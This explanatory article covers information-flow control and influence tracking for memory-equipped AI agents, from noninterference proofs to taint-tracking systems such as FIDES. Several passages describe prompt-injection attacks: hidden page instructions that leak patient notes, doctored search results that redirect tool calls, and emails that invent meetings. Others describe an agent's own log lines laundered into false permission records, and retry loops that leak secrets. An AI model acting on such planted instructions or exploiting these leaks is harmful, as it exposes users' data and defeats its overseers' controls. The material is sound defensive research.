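# Tracking which stored information actually influenced an AI agent's decisions

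## What it means for stored information to influence an agent

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model picks actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, based on text the program gives it. Much of that text comes from storage, such as notes from last week, company files, and records of earlier conversations. Influence tracking is the attempt to find out which of those items affected a particular action. This is hard because an agent can receive an item and still act exactly as it would have without it. Some methods come from computer security, where researchers have studied the movement of information through programs since the 1970s. Others come from machine learning, where researchers have techniques for attributing a model's output to parts of its input. Many of these methods are older than agents with memories, and some work better for such agents than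 others.

### How stored text gets into a model call

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software running the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats until the output is complete. A model call is one pass from input text to finished output. Because the choice of token is usually random, the same input can lead to different outputs, so a claim about what a model does with an input is a claim about how likely each output is.

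The context window is the maximum amount of text available to a call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, everything in the request counts toward this limit: standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, tool definitions and the new output. The largest windows hold a million tokens. Training data is not part of the window, but it shapes the model's weights, the fixed numbers inside the function. Any output could therefore come from knowledge in the weights, even when a stored note with the same content was in the window.

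A model alone produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how that text leads to action. A developer describes a tool and its inputs. The model emits a structured request naming the tool and its arguments, and ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result in a new request to the model, along with the original messages and the model's earlier response. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. This is the agent loop, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Because each new request to the model includes the contents of the earlier ones, text that entered at the third step is still there at the tenth unless the program removes it.

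Long jobs outgrow any window, so developers give agents a memory store outside it. The store can be a folder. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes files that the agent creates, updates and deletes, and opens again in later sessions when it needs them. It can also be a database that the program searches. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, write one step of an agent with a store as

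> yₜ ~ f_θ( φ(oₜ, sₜ) ⊕ ψ(Mₜ; qₜ) )

The output yₜ at step t is sampled from the model f with weights θ. The first term contains the agent's latest observation, oₜ, and any other state, sₜ. In the second term, Mₜ is the store, qₜ is a query, and ψ is the function that retrieves information from the store. The operator ⊕ joins the two terms, often by concatenating their text. The store affects the output only through ψ, and θ does not change.

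In the simplest and most common design, ψ is top-k retrieval. An embedding model converts the query and every entry into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program ranks the entries by similarity to the query and passes on the top k. If the developer sets k to five, the program passes on five entries even if fewer are relevant to the task. Whether an entry is passed on also depends on the other entries in the store. If one of the top five is removed, the sixth is passed on instead.

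### Five states of an entry

An entry is one item in the store. With respect to a given action it can be in any of these states:

1. **Stored.** The entry exists in the store when the agent acts.
2. **Delivered.** Its text, or part of it, is in the input of the model call that produced the action.
3. **Attended to.** The model's internal computation gave weight to the entry's tokens.
4. **Used in the output.** Something in the output derives from the entry, whether a phrase, a number or a choice between options.
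5. **Decisive for the action.** Had the entry been absent or different, the agent would have done something else.

A stored entry influences an agent's output if changing or removing the entry would have changed the output or how likely it was. Influence is a matter of degree, and an entry can have some without being decisive.

An entry can reach any of the first four states and get no further. *Memory Tax* (2026) shows how entries can stall at the first. Its experiments count how many rounds of retrieval it takes to recover all the evidence for a query. In the first round, memory systems that rework their material did this for fewer queries than plain retrieval over raw text, because splitting, diluting or rephrasing a passage can lower its ranking even when nothing is lost. An entry that is delivered may still get little attention. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language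 models, every token can attend to every other, as Anthropic notes, so the model has access to the whole context window but gives different weight to each part. Losses at later stages can be large. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) judged most delivered entries in 8,000 recorded runs irrelevant and most of the relevant ones unused.

Published vocabularies divide the sequence into similar stages. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates preservation, access, utilization and behavioral effect, and warns that a record's presence in the context does not establish that the agent used it. The paper uses "behavioral effect" to mean a net improvement on the task, which is narrower than decisiveness because a note that leads an agent to make a mistake is decisive without improving the result.

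*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of execution records, comes closer to the distinction needed here. Its Use relation, which the list above calls delivered, holds when the software supplied an item to a step, and it "asserts no influence and no support". Depend-on holds when the step would have had other arguments, or otherwise gone differently, had the item been absent or different. The survey notes that "a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one". Trigger covers whether the step happened at all. For a payment, the amount would fall under Depend-on, and whether the agent paid at all would fall under Trigger. Use can be read directly from the log. Depend-on always has to be inferred, typically by running the step again with the item removed or altered. Trigger also has to be inferred, unless the software itself launched the step in response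 to an event.

An access log can therefore establish only the first two states, because it records events outside the model, such as which file the program opened and which text went into the request. Attention happens inside the model. Decisiveness depends on what would have happened if the entry had been missing or different, which a record of the actual run cannot show. Even delivery requires a careful log, since, as Xu and colleagues point out, an agent may receive an entry in full or only as a search preview, and some software inserts memory into an outgoing request without saving it in its own history. Many logs are designed for other purposes. The audit log in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* tracks changes to memories and the agent and session each one came from, but not what effect the memories later had.

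Influence cannot be safely inferred from an action's resemblance to a stored entry or from the model's own account of its reasons. Xu and colleagues observe that the agent may have had the same information elsewhere in its context window, or have planned the action before the entry arrived. Wang and colleagues treat the model's account as a self-report, because the model may cite a passage that did not shape its answer or fail to mention a memory that did.

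### Where the difference matters

If an auditor wants to know why an agent made a bad payment and has only a delivery log, any entry in the window could be the cause. Blaming one entry is a claim about what would have happened without it. Wang and colleagues write that when agents work in teams, a log records that one agent sent a message, "never that the outcome would have differed without it".

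The log lists too many entries in an audit, but it can list too few after a company deletes someone's personal data at their request. No later log will show a delivery of the deleted entry, yet *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that deleting a source record does not necessarily remove its influence from the summaries and procedures the agent derived from it.

Bad memories raise the same difficulty, and their damage can compound. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment on an agent whose memory recorded who had permitted what. For three rounds, the experimenters wrote the agent's own log line for each request back into the history, while a control run received neutral text instead. The component that writes the memory treated those lines as evidence of authority and created 171 permission records that cited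 only the agent's own lines, against 4 in the control. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the rate of correct actions on legitimate work ended 14.3 points below the control. In the cybersecurity tasks, the final memories also held fewer genuine permissions, 4.4 per chain of updates against 5.8, and the paper does not establish which of the written-back lines caused that loss. Without knowing this, someone repairing the memory would have to remove every suspect line, along with any useful information it contained.

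The fourth use is defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will later read. If a defence assumes that everything the agent reads influences it, then everything the agent does after opening an outside page is suspect, including legitimate work. Checking only for copied text misses attacks that change what the agent does without the attacker's words appearing in its output.

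### Sources, sinks and two kinds of flow

A source is a place where tracked information enters a system, and a sink is an action whose dependence on that information matters. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts both terms to agents. A source is any tool whose result may contain text an attacker controls, such as a web search or a memory lookup, and a sink is any tool with security-relevant effects, such as sending an email or running code. Someone studying memory in general can treat every entry as a source, hostile or not. A label is a mark on data that records its origin, secrecy or trustworthiness. In *Ghost in the Agent*, a label identifies the source event and includes a confidence score between 0 and 1.

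The idea of a flow is much older. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, proposed that information flows from x to y whenever a program transfers what x holds to y, or uses it to derive what it transfers to y. The plain case is an explicit flow, as in the assignment `y := x`. Their example of an implicit flow takes one line, with x either 0 or 1:

> y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

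If x is 0, the condition holds and y becomes 0. If x is 1, the condition fails, the second assignment never runs, and y stays at 1. Either way, y ends up equal to x, although no statement copies x into y. The second case is awkward because the only assignment that ran, `y := 1`, does not mention x, yet anyone who sees the final y learns what x was.

Cai and colleagues apply the distinction between explicit and implicit flows to language models. A flow is explicit if fragments of the source appear in the result, possibly reworded, and implicit if the source controls the decision to produce the result without its content appearing there. In their explicit scenario, a web page contains a hidden instruction to put a confidential patient note into a research memo in polished language. The memo then contains the diagnosis and treatment, but no exact string from the source. In their implicit scenario,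 a doctored search result contains a notice that all material must be sent to an outside address before any local step, and the agent calls a tool that sends data out when it would normally have called one that runs code. This scenario is less purely implicit than they suggest, because the attacker's web address appears in the call's arguments. They mention a clearer example in passing, in which the agent must run a certain tool if an email contains the word "urgent", and the call need not include anything from the email.

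An analyst can find an `if` statement in an ordinary program and see which variable it tests, but a language model has no such statement because its branching takes place in arithmetic over the weights. Anyone who relies on an agent's log therefore faces roughly the same limitation as the first security mechanisms. Denning and Denning describe systems that controlled only which objects a process could read and write, and that required every input to be cleared for every output "even if some outputs depend on only a subset of the inputs". These systems were easy to build because they did not analyze the program itself.

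### A refund agent

In an invented example that combines the hard cases, a shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer asks for $80 back. The refund tool is the sink. The agent's information store holds six entries, and retrieval delivers five of them. Over repeated runs of the same model call, the agent approves the refund with probability 0.99.

| Entry | Content | Delivered? | Hard case |
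|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refunds up to $100 are allowed | Yes | Duplicate |
| Second note | The same rule again | Yes | Duplicate |
| Address | The customer's shipping address | Yes | Delivered but irrelevant |
| Fraud note | The account is not flagged for fraud | Yes | Condition not triggered |
| Refund log | Past refunds, nearly all approved | Yes | Background habit |
| Warranty note | How to book a repair | No | Never delivered |

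The rule and the second note overdetermine the approval. Either one permits the refund without the other, so removing just one changes nothing. Removing both might well turn the approval into a refusal. Testing entries one at a time can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that neither mattered, when together they are the reason for the refund.

The address had no influence on the agent's decision. A tracking method should be able to report this, even though the address was in the context window next to the rule and looks the same as the rule in the log.

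The fraud note works like the failed condition in the one-line program: the account carries no flag, so nothing happens. If the shop deletes the note, the agent probably still approves, because a missing fraud warning looks much like a clean record. If the shop changes the note to record a flag, the agent refuses. The definition of influence covers entries that are "different or absent", and here those two comparisons give opposite answers, so anyone who reports a result for the fraud note has to state which one they made.

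The refund log contains nothing about this customer or this $80, so it can affect the decision only by making approval seem routine. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.99 with the log and would have been 0.97 without it. Then the log changes the decision in two cases out of a hundred, but this effect can't be detected from a single run, and none of the log's text appears in the output. The same log might have a much larger effect in a case the rule did not cover.

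The warranty note was not in the model call, so it cannot have affected this approval if the five delivered entries are held fixed and none of them derives from it. But the note could still matter through retrieval, because different wording might have ranked it higher and pushed the address out. Retrieval also complicates testing the address. If someone deletes the address from the store and reruns the whole agent, the warranty note takes the free place, so the test changes two things at once. Noninterference, the security guarantee that no change to certain inputs can affect certain outputs, therefore has to cover retrieval as well as the model call.

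## Noninterference: proving that an input could not have mattered

Noninterference is computer security's strictest standard for independence from an input. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for shared computers, where one user's secret work must not affect what another user sees. Under their definition, if two runs differ only in their protected inputs, an observer without access to those inputs must see identical outputs in both.

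For an agent with a store, the protected inputs can be any chosen entries, and the observable outputs can be its calls to a sensitive tool. The guarantee is then

> if M₁ ≈ M₂, then out(x, M₁) = out(x, M₂), for all x, M₁ and M₂

M₁ and M₂ are two possible stores, and M₁ ≈ M₂ means that they agree on everything except the protected entries. The symbol x stands for the agent's other inputs, such as the customer's request and the developer's instructions, and "out" is the output the observer can see. The formula covers every x and every such pair of stores, including requests that no customer has ever made.

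Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the original definition in a slightly different form, which deletes the protected inputs instead of varying them:

> test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is a sequence of actions by various users, a is a final action whose output someone observes, and dom(a) is the observer's security domain. The purge function removes from α every action by a domain that must not interfere with dom(a). The equation must hold for all α and a.

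Requiring that deleting protected actions never changes an output is equivalent to requiring that varying them never does. If deletion never changes an output, two sequences that differ only in protected actions must both produce the same output as their common purged version, and so the same output as each other. Conversely, the two-run formula covers deletion because the purged sequence is one of the variations. In the refund example, deleting the fraud note and changing it gave opposite answers. That conflict can't arise here, because a guarantee over all inputs requires the output to stay the same in both cases.

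The same formula works for trust. *SPA* (2026) describes secrecy and trust as mirror images. It follows the Bell–LaPadula model in keeping secret data from unauthorized readers, and the Biba model in keeping untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. To switch from secrecy to trust, a developer makes the untrusted entries the protected ones and the sensitive tool calls the observable outputs. To study influence alone, a developer can protect a single harmless entry.

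Agents add randomness, so two runs with identical stores can already differ. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, give a version that compares probabilities:

> if M₁ ≈ M₂, then Pr[out(x, M₁) = o] = Pr[out(x, M₂) = o], for every observable output o

If the observer sees only part of the output, we add up the probabilities of all full outputs that look the same to that observer. For someone who sees only whether a refund went through, every wording of an approval counts as one outcome. Even a small effect violates the definition. The refund log moved the chance of approval only from 0.97 to 0.99, but it violates the definition just as an entry that reversed the decision would.

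### A proof that covers agent programs

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands prove a form of noninterference for agents. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language (formally, a lambda calculus) with built-in operations for talking to a language model. Their main theorem covers every program in the language, including those that run code written by a model. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

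Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Sending a message raises the conversation's label to cover that message. The model's reply and anything that code in the reply computes inherit the conversation's label. The proof treats each reply as dependent on every message in the conversation, so it doesn't have to establish which ones shaped the reply. To keep labelled text out of later calls to the model, a programmer can clear the conversation or fork it, which means holding a side exchange on a copy and then discarding the copy.

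Labels alone do not protect a secret that determines whether a program sends a message. Suppose a program tells the model "Set x = true" if a secret is true and otherwise sends nothing. Raising the conversation's label when the program sends the message protects only the runs that send it. In the other runs the conversation stays public, and the missing message reveals the secret, much as the skipped assignment did in Denning and Denning's one-line program. LLMbda stops the program before it can send the message, but an observer who notices that the program stopped can still learn the secret.

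Garby and colleagues accept that leak, as most such guarantees do, and prove a termination-insensitive property: protected data may affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees. Stating this for random programs takes some care. They report first trying to compare the output probabilities of only those runs that finish, which turned out to be the wrong definition. Their final version keeps the unfinished runs in the accounts. The probabilities of a program's results may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is its chance of never finishing. Two such distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, are compatible if there is a third, ω, with

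> μ₁(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ₂(o) ≤ ω(o) for every o, and Σ ω(o) ≤ 1

The theorem is that inputs which look the same to an observer always produce compatible distributions of what that observer sees. Two distributions are compatible if the larger probabilities for each outcome add up to at most 1, because they could then become equal if the program finished more often. Suppose an agent approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and otherwise gets stuck, and that changing a protected entry makes these probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The larger values add up to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the distributions are compatible. The refund log fails this test because approval and refusal have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 with the log and 0.97 and 0.03 without it, and the larger values add up to 1.02. When programs always finish, as in the refund example, compatible distributions must be exactly equal. In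 general, the statistical distance between two compatible distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities) is at most the average chance of not finishing. Both are 0.1 for the agent that can get stuck.

The proof constructs ω using a second way of running the program, which skips any computation that acquires a label the observer may not see and returns an empty placeholder instead. Skipping can only remove opportunities to get stuck, so every visible result is at least as likely as in the real program. The skipping version also behaves identically on two inputs that differ only in protected data, because it never computes with that data. It therefore gives each visible result at least as much probability as the real program does on either input, and its probabilities sum to at most one.

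The theorem holds even if the model misbehaves or follows malicious text, provided that each reply comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the conversation. A model service with a hidden memory shared between calls would break that assumption. Developers must also label their data sources correctly and put checks in front of the sinks. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their data sources sit inside the program, whereas a deployed agent reads from outside systems.

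The program's boundary also matters for the termination leak. Leaking one bit per run may be tolerable, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection, has a retry loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Someone who controls the retries could extract a secret one bit at a time.

Many useful tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda also has endorsement, an operation that relabels such data as trusted. In one example, a model reads an untrusted email and chooses a category, which the program endorses and uses as the subject line of its reply. The email's sender can then influence a trusted output, which noninterference for trust rules out. For programs with endorsement, Garby and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that untrusted data has no effect on trusted outputs, but they do prove that secrets stay protected,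 whatever the untrusted inputs contain and however the program relabels them.

Some restrictions on endorsement reduce the damage. Endorsement has no effect in code that runs because of data still labelled untrusted, so an attacker cannot simply supply an endorsement. An earlier endorsement can remove that protection, however. A program can also limit endorsement to a fixed list of n values, which gives an attacker at most log₂ n bits of choice, or two bits for a list of four categories. Garby and colleagues have not formally proved this bound for their construction, and some values, such as account numbers, do not fit on a short list. In tests on simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as a comparable agent without checks. The rare failures occurred when the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file and the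 agent endorsed what it read there.

### Interference as causation

Noninterference sounds like a claim about causes, and McLean had tried to include causal factors in such definitions: McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, calls their proper treatment "very tricky". Tschantz and colleagues prove an exact correspondence instead. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which an experimenter sets a variable to a value and leaves the rest of the system to respond. A variable X has an effect on Y, with the other inputs Z held at z, if there are two values x₁ and x₂ such that

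> the distribution of Y after setting X = x₁ and Z = z differs from its distribution after setting X = x₂ and Z = z

Their theorem is that a system has interference if and only if, for some fixed setting of the unprotected inputs, the protected inputs affect the observable outputs. The equivalence follows closely from the definitions, since both compare what happens when only the protected inputs change. It is useful in practice because an analyst who cannot read a system's code can look for information flow the way a medical researcher looks for the effect of a drug.

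Tschantz and colleagues developed the method to find out how websites use visitors' data. They give many separate browser sessions randomly chosen histories and compare the advertisements that come back. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed systematically beforehand. They then use a permutation test to calculate how often randomly regrouping the results would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

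The same method works on the refund agent. Suppose the shop runs the request ten times and, in five runs chosen at random, changes the fraud note to record a flag. The agent refuses in those five and approves in the others. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only one puts all the refusals in the flagged group. The probability of getting this split by chance is 1/252, or about 0.4%, which is strong evidence that the note can affect the decision. A flow in one setting is enough to establish interference, so the shop does not have to test others.

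This kind of evidence is not proof. Tschantz and colleagues show that no analysis based only on a system's inputs and outputs can report interference without some risk of being wrong, because a system that ignores its inputs might have produced the same outputs. In their setting, analysts also cannot reset the system between trials. People who run their own agent can reset it, which removes much of the difficulty, and they can add runs until a chance result is as unlikely as they want.

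No number of runs can establish that there is no flow. Tschantz and colleagues prove that analyses which report noninterference are also unsound, since a system may behave identically on every tested input and differently on one that nobody tried. Resetting the agent does not help, because there are far too many possible requests and stores to test. Randomness makes testing even harder. Even in a single setting, the shop would need roughly 800 runs with the refund log and 800 without it for about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.99 and 0.97 at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a smaller difference would take more runs, and no finite sample can show that two probabilities are exactly equal. Tschantz and colleagues leave detecting noninterference to future work. Garby and colleagues could prove noninterference because they worked from the rules of a programming language instead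 of inferring it from outputs.

### Why almost anything delivered interferes

For an agent that reads its memory through a language model, noninterference leads to an awkward conclusion. The argument has two premises and two steps:

1. Noninterference covers every value of a protected entry and every setting of the other inputs.
2. For almost any delivered text, there is some setting of the other inputs in which changing the text changes the model's output.
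3. Almost every delivered entry therefore interferes with the output of the model call.
4. A guarantee that an entry cannot affect an action must therefore come from keeping the entry out of the call that chooses the action.

The claim about coverage is true by definition, but a developer could choose a narrower guarantee. The shop might care only about refund requests under its current instructions, and within that range the address might make no difference to approvals. Someone would still have to prove this for a neural network with an enormous number of possible inputs. *GIF* (2026) rejects noninterference as a target for agents partly for this reason, arguing that attempts to establish zero flow end up "either overly conservative or computationally intractable".

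The claim about delivered text has a mathematical defence and an informal one, which is that an instruction elsewhere in the context can make almost anything matter. The customer's address played no part in the $80 refund, but it would decide the outcome if the instructions told the agent to refuse customers in Ohio. The output probabilities would change even if the model followed that instruction only some of the time. Noninterference has to hold in all settings, so the address fails the test even if the shop never adopts the Ohio rule.

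*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different inputs to a standard transformer almost never produce the same internal state at the last token, the state from which the model predicts the next one. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper constructs weights for which the distance is not zero, so randomly chosen starting weights give different states with probability one. It also proves that ordinary training does not undo this.

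*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from internal states to next-token probabilities. Changing even one token of a delivered entry therefore almost surely changes those probabilities. This holds in every setting, even without an instruction such as the Ohio rule. If an observer can see text the model generates by ordinary random sampling, exact probabilistic noninterference fails for essentially every delivered entry.

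The theorem does not fully cover a running agent. The proof uses real numbers, but computers round them, and rounding could make two different results equal. Nikolaou and colleagues found no such collisions in about five billion pairs of prompts, or in a more concentrated search of more than 343 billion further pairs for each model. Storing the weights at lower precision did not produce any either. But these tests compared internal states, not the probabilities of actions. A small change in probabilities can be lost when software always picks the most likely token, or when an observer sees only approval or refusal. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the change, which could be far too small to matter. For a coarse output such as a refund decision, the Ohio example is the better support, because the effect there can be large.

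An agent containing such a call violates noninterference only if the call's output reaches the sink. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must forward a user's three latest emails. The program stores the emails in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model writes a request to send that variable to the recipient, and ordinary code fills in the text afterwards. The emails' contents cannot affect the model's decision to send a message or its choice of recipient, although they make up the whole body of the message. Noninterference can therefore hold for one part of an action and fail for another.

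The model cannot make decisions about text that is kept out of the call. An agent that has to complete the tasks on a to-do list, for example, needs to see the list. Costa and colleagues judge full noninterference "too restrictive" for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after a tool call that might have read a secret. They use explicit secrecy instead, a weaker property that covers only explicit flows.

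Another reply is to let a separate model read the entry but return only a restricted answer. Costa and colleagues note that a yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit. This is an improvement over free text, which could carry an attacker's whole message. But noninterference requires zero bits, and one bit is enough to decide whether the shop pays a refund. Restricting the answer limits the entry's influence without removing it, so the conclusion about noninterference still holds.

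### Two entries in the refund agent

The fraud note interferes with the refund decision, since the agent would refuse the refund if the note recorded a flag. The shop could achieve noninterference by withholding the note, but the agent would then approve refunds for flagged accounts too. The note is meant to affect the decision, so a violation of noninterference is not necessarily a fault.

The model call satisfies noninterference with respect to the undelivered warranty note when the delivered text is held fixed. The agent as a whole does not, because the note's wording can affect which entries retrieval delivers. To prevent this, the program has to exclude protected entries before it ranks anything. If it removed them after the search, a warranty note in the top five would still take a place and leave only four entries to deliver. Even with exclusion before ranking, the guarantee fails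 if a delivered entry derives from the excluded one.

### What a violation implies about one run

Noninterference is a claim about all runs. If it holds for an entry, that entry had no influence on the observable output of any run, including the one an auditor is investigating. A single run in which the entry influenced the output is enough to disprove it. A violation shows only that the entry makes a difference for some request and some pair of stores. These may have nothing in common with the run under investigation, so a violation does not prove that the entry influenced that run.

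The address had no influence on the $80 refund, but it violates noninterference because it could change the decision if the shop had a rule about Ohio, which it does not. The fraud note violates noninterference for a reason much closer to the actual case, but that still does not settle whether the note influenced this approval. To find out, an auditor has to keep the request and the other entries as they were, choose an alternative to the note, and compare the probabilities of approval. An auditor who proves noninterference for an entry can therefore clear it of blame for a bad payment, but a violation is not enough to show that an entry was to blame.

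## Taint tracking: labelling everything an output could depend on

Taint tracking follows data through a single run. The program labels each piece of data as it enters, copies that label to everything it computes from the data, and checks the labels before a sensitive action. An auditor explaining a bad payment cares about one run, so taint tracking seems closer to what the auditor needs than a guarantee about all possible runs. Its usefulness depends on how precisely the program can copy labels, and a language model provides very little information about which labels its output should carry.

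### How labels combine

The rules for combining labels come from Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She starts with a finite set of security classes and a relation A → B, meaning that information in class A may flow into class B. If a program computes something from one value in class A and another in class B, the result belongs to the join A ⊕ B, which has two defining properties:

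> A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B
>
> if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

The first property makes the result at least as restricted as each ingredient. The second keeps it from being more restricted than necessary, since any place that may receive both ingredients separately may also receive the result. Classes ordered this way, with a join and a lowest class, form a lattice.

Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and the join of two labels is their union. A bill that draws on a treatment record and a bank balance gets the label {medical, financial}. It may go into a file cleared for both categories or for all three, but not into one cleared only for medical data.

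The same construction works when the labels are lists of people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, so for secrecy the join is the intersection of the lists. If the lists instead record who could have written each document, all four people could have influenced the summary, so the join is the union.

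Denning assumes that the join does not depend on which function the program computes. Multiplying a secret number by zero always gives zero, but the zero still gets the secret's label. The method therefore over-labelled some results from the beginning.

### Tracking labels in ordinary programs

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known practical tracker, first built in 2010 to find out what Android apps did with private data. Its sources included the GPS receiver and the address book, and its main sink was the network. TaintDroid stored a 32-bit tag beside every variable, with one bit for each kind of information. When an app combined two variables, the result received the bits of both. Files on disk and messages between apps also carried tags. When tagged data left the phone, TaintDroid recorded the tag, the app and the destination. Of 30 popular apps in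 the 2010 test, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers.

This worked because the Android interpreter ran each app one instruction at a time, and each instruction specifies which variables it reads and writes. It still missed implicit flows. If an app tested a secret with an `if` statement and then sent a constant chosen according to the result, the constant had no label. Enck and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. Trackers that worked on raw machine instructions could label too much. If the stack pointer, which programs use to find their local data, wrongly acquired a label, the label spread to almost everything.

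Some of the phone's code ran outside the interpreter, in libraries that TaintDroid could not track. TaintDroid let these libraries run and tagged their results afterwards. This was reasonable because the libraries came with the phone and their behavior was known, so a programmer could write down which inputs each result depended on.

### No such rule for a language model

A model call resembles one of those libraries. Labelled text goes in and unlabelled text comes out, and nobody can write a rule stating which inputs the output depends on. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this missing rule a dataflow summary in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*. They point out that a model may copy an input, paraphrase it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it, and may treat the same input differently in another prompt.

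LLMbda gives each reply the label of the whole conversation, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nothing more precise is safe at present:

> label(output) = label(e₁) ⊕ label(e₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are all the pieces of text in the call, used or not. Some of the systems in Denning's paper treated a whole process this way. A process could read only from classes that were allowed to flow into its own, and write only to classes that its own was allowed to flow into. Denning notes that this covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones, because everything that gets from an input to an output passes through the class of the process. Within one call, the rule also catches every influence on a model's output, because the output carries an entry's label whether the model quotes the entry or the entry only affects a decision.

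Labelling everything an output could depend on raises many false alarms. Xu, Cheng and colleagues collected 353 pairs, each made up of a prompt input and a dangerous operation later in the same program, such as running a shell command. Human reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could affect that operation. Labelling everything caught all 110 real cases but also flagged the other 243, a precision of 31.2%.

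Only 26 of the 243 false alarms involved an input labelled as ignored by the model, so the model call did not cause most of them. The code after the call probably accounts for much of the rest. In the full collection of 8,119 inputs, just 7% left no trace in the output, according to a panel of three language models. These inputs are a favorable case for the rule because a programmer put each one into the prompt for a reason. Retrieval is less selective, and most of the entries delivered in the recorded agent runs described earlier were irrelevant. The rule should therefore over-label an agent's memory much more than a hand-written prompt.

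### FIDES step by step

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues presented in 2025, builds a complete agent around this rule. Every label has a secrecy part and a trust part. The planner, which is the code that chooses between querying the model, calling a tool and answering the user, runs in a labelled loop:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request enter the conversation history, normally as trusted and public. The history's label is the join of the labels of its messages.
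2. The program sends the history to the model. The reply gets the join of the labels on the history and the tool definitions.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the call gets a label, and so does each argument. The program compares these labels with a policy and refuses to run the tool if they violate it.
4. If the tool runs, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets that label too.
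5. The result enters the history, and the loop starts again.

One policy allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows an argument to be sent through a channel, such as an email, only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the argument. Both checks are ordinary code that compares labels. They don't have to recognize an attack, so clever wording doesn't help an injection get past them.

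In this simple form, the agent is nearly useless after it opens one untrusted email, because the email's label stays on the history and every later call inherits it. FIDES therefore keeps some results out of the history. When a tool returns data, the program hides a field in a variable, as in the email-forwarding example, only if the field's label would raise the history's label. Trusted fields stay visible, so the model might see when an email arrived but not what it said.

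A hidden value keeps its own label when the program later inserts it into a tool call, so one call can contain parts with different labels. A policy for sending messages can require both the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, while allowing a body from an untrusted web page.

Sometimes the agent has to know what a variable contains before it can choose its next step. FIDES then uses the restricted answers mentioned earlier: a separate model without tools reads the variable, and the program forces its answer into a type that the planner has specified. The types form a small lattice of their own, ordered by how much they can carry:

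> yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

The answer's label includes its type, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes or no differently from an untrusted paragraph. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner queries the separate model to find out whether the emails contain a request, and the answer must be yes or no. The planner reads this answer and, if it is yes, queries the model for the date, time and participants. It stores these in a variable and passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

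The type limits how much information an attacker can convey but doesn't ensure that the information is true. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related system, warns that a manipulated model can still return a false answer that the type allows. In the calendar example, an attacker can use an email to invent the meeting and choose its date and guests. The information let in also adds up across questions, so a planner that asks twenty yes-or-no questions may let in twenty bits.

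### What explicit secrecy promises

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the agent's stored data, and let g be the combined effect on that data of the steps that one particular run took. The property requires that

> if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on all public data

To check noninterference, we would run the agent again on d₂ and let it choose different steps. Explicit secrecy requires only that no secret data ends up in public places when the steps are held fixed. Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result, then books an appointment if the result is positive and archives the file if it is negative. Neither call contains anything from the result, so each path on its own satisfies explicit secrecy, even though anyone who sees which tool ran knows the result.

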